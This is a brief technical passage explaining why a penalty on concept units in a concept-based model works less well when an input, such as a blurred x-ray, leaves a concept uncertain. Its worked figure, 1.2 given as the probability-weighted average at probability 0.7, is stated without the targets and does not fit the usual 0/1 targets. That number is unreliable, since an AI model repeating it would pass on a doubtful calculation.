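The penalty works less well when the input leaves a concept uncertain. If a blurred x-ray has a 0.7 chance of showing a spur, the expected squared error is lowest when the unit outputs 1.2, the probability-weighted average of the two targets, so the output still depends on how clear the image is. The penalty also restricts what each unit can carry, so it can't make up for missing concepts. A model that fully satisfies it can predict the label no better than the true concepts allow.
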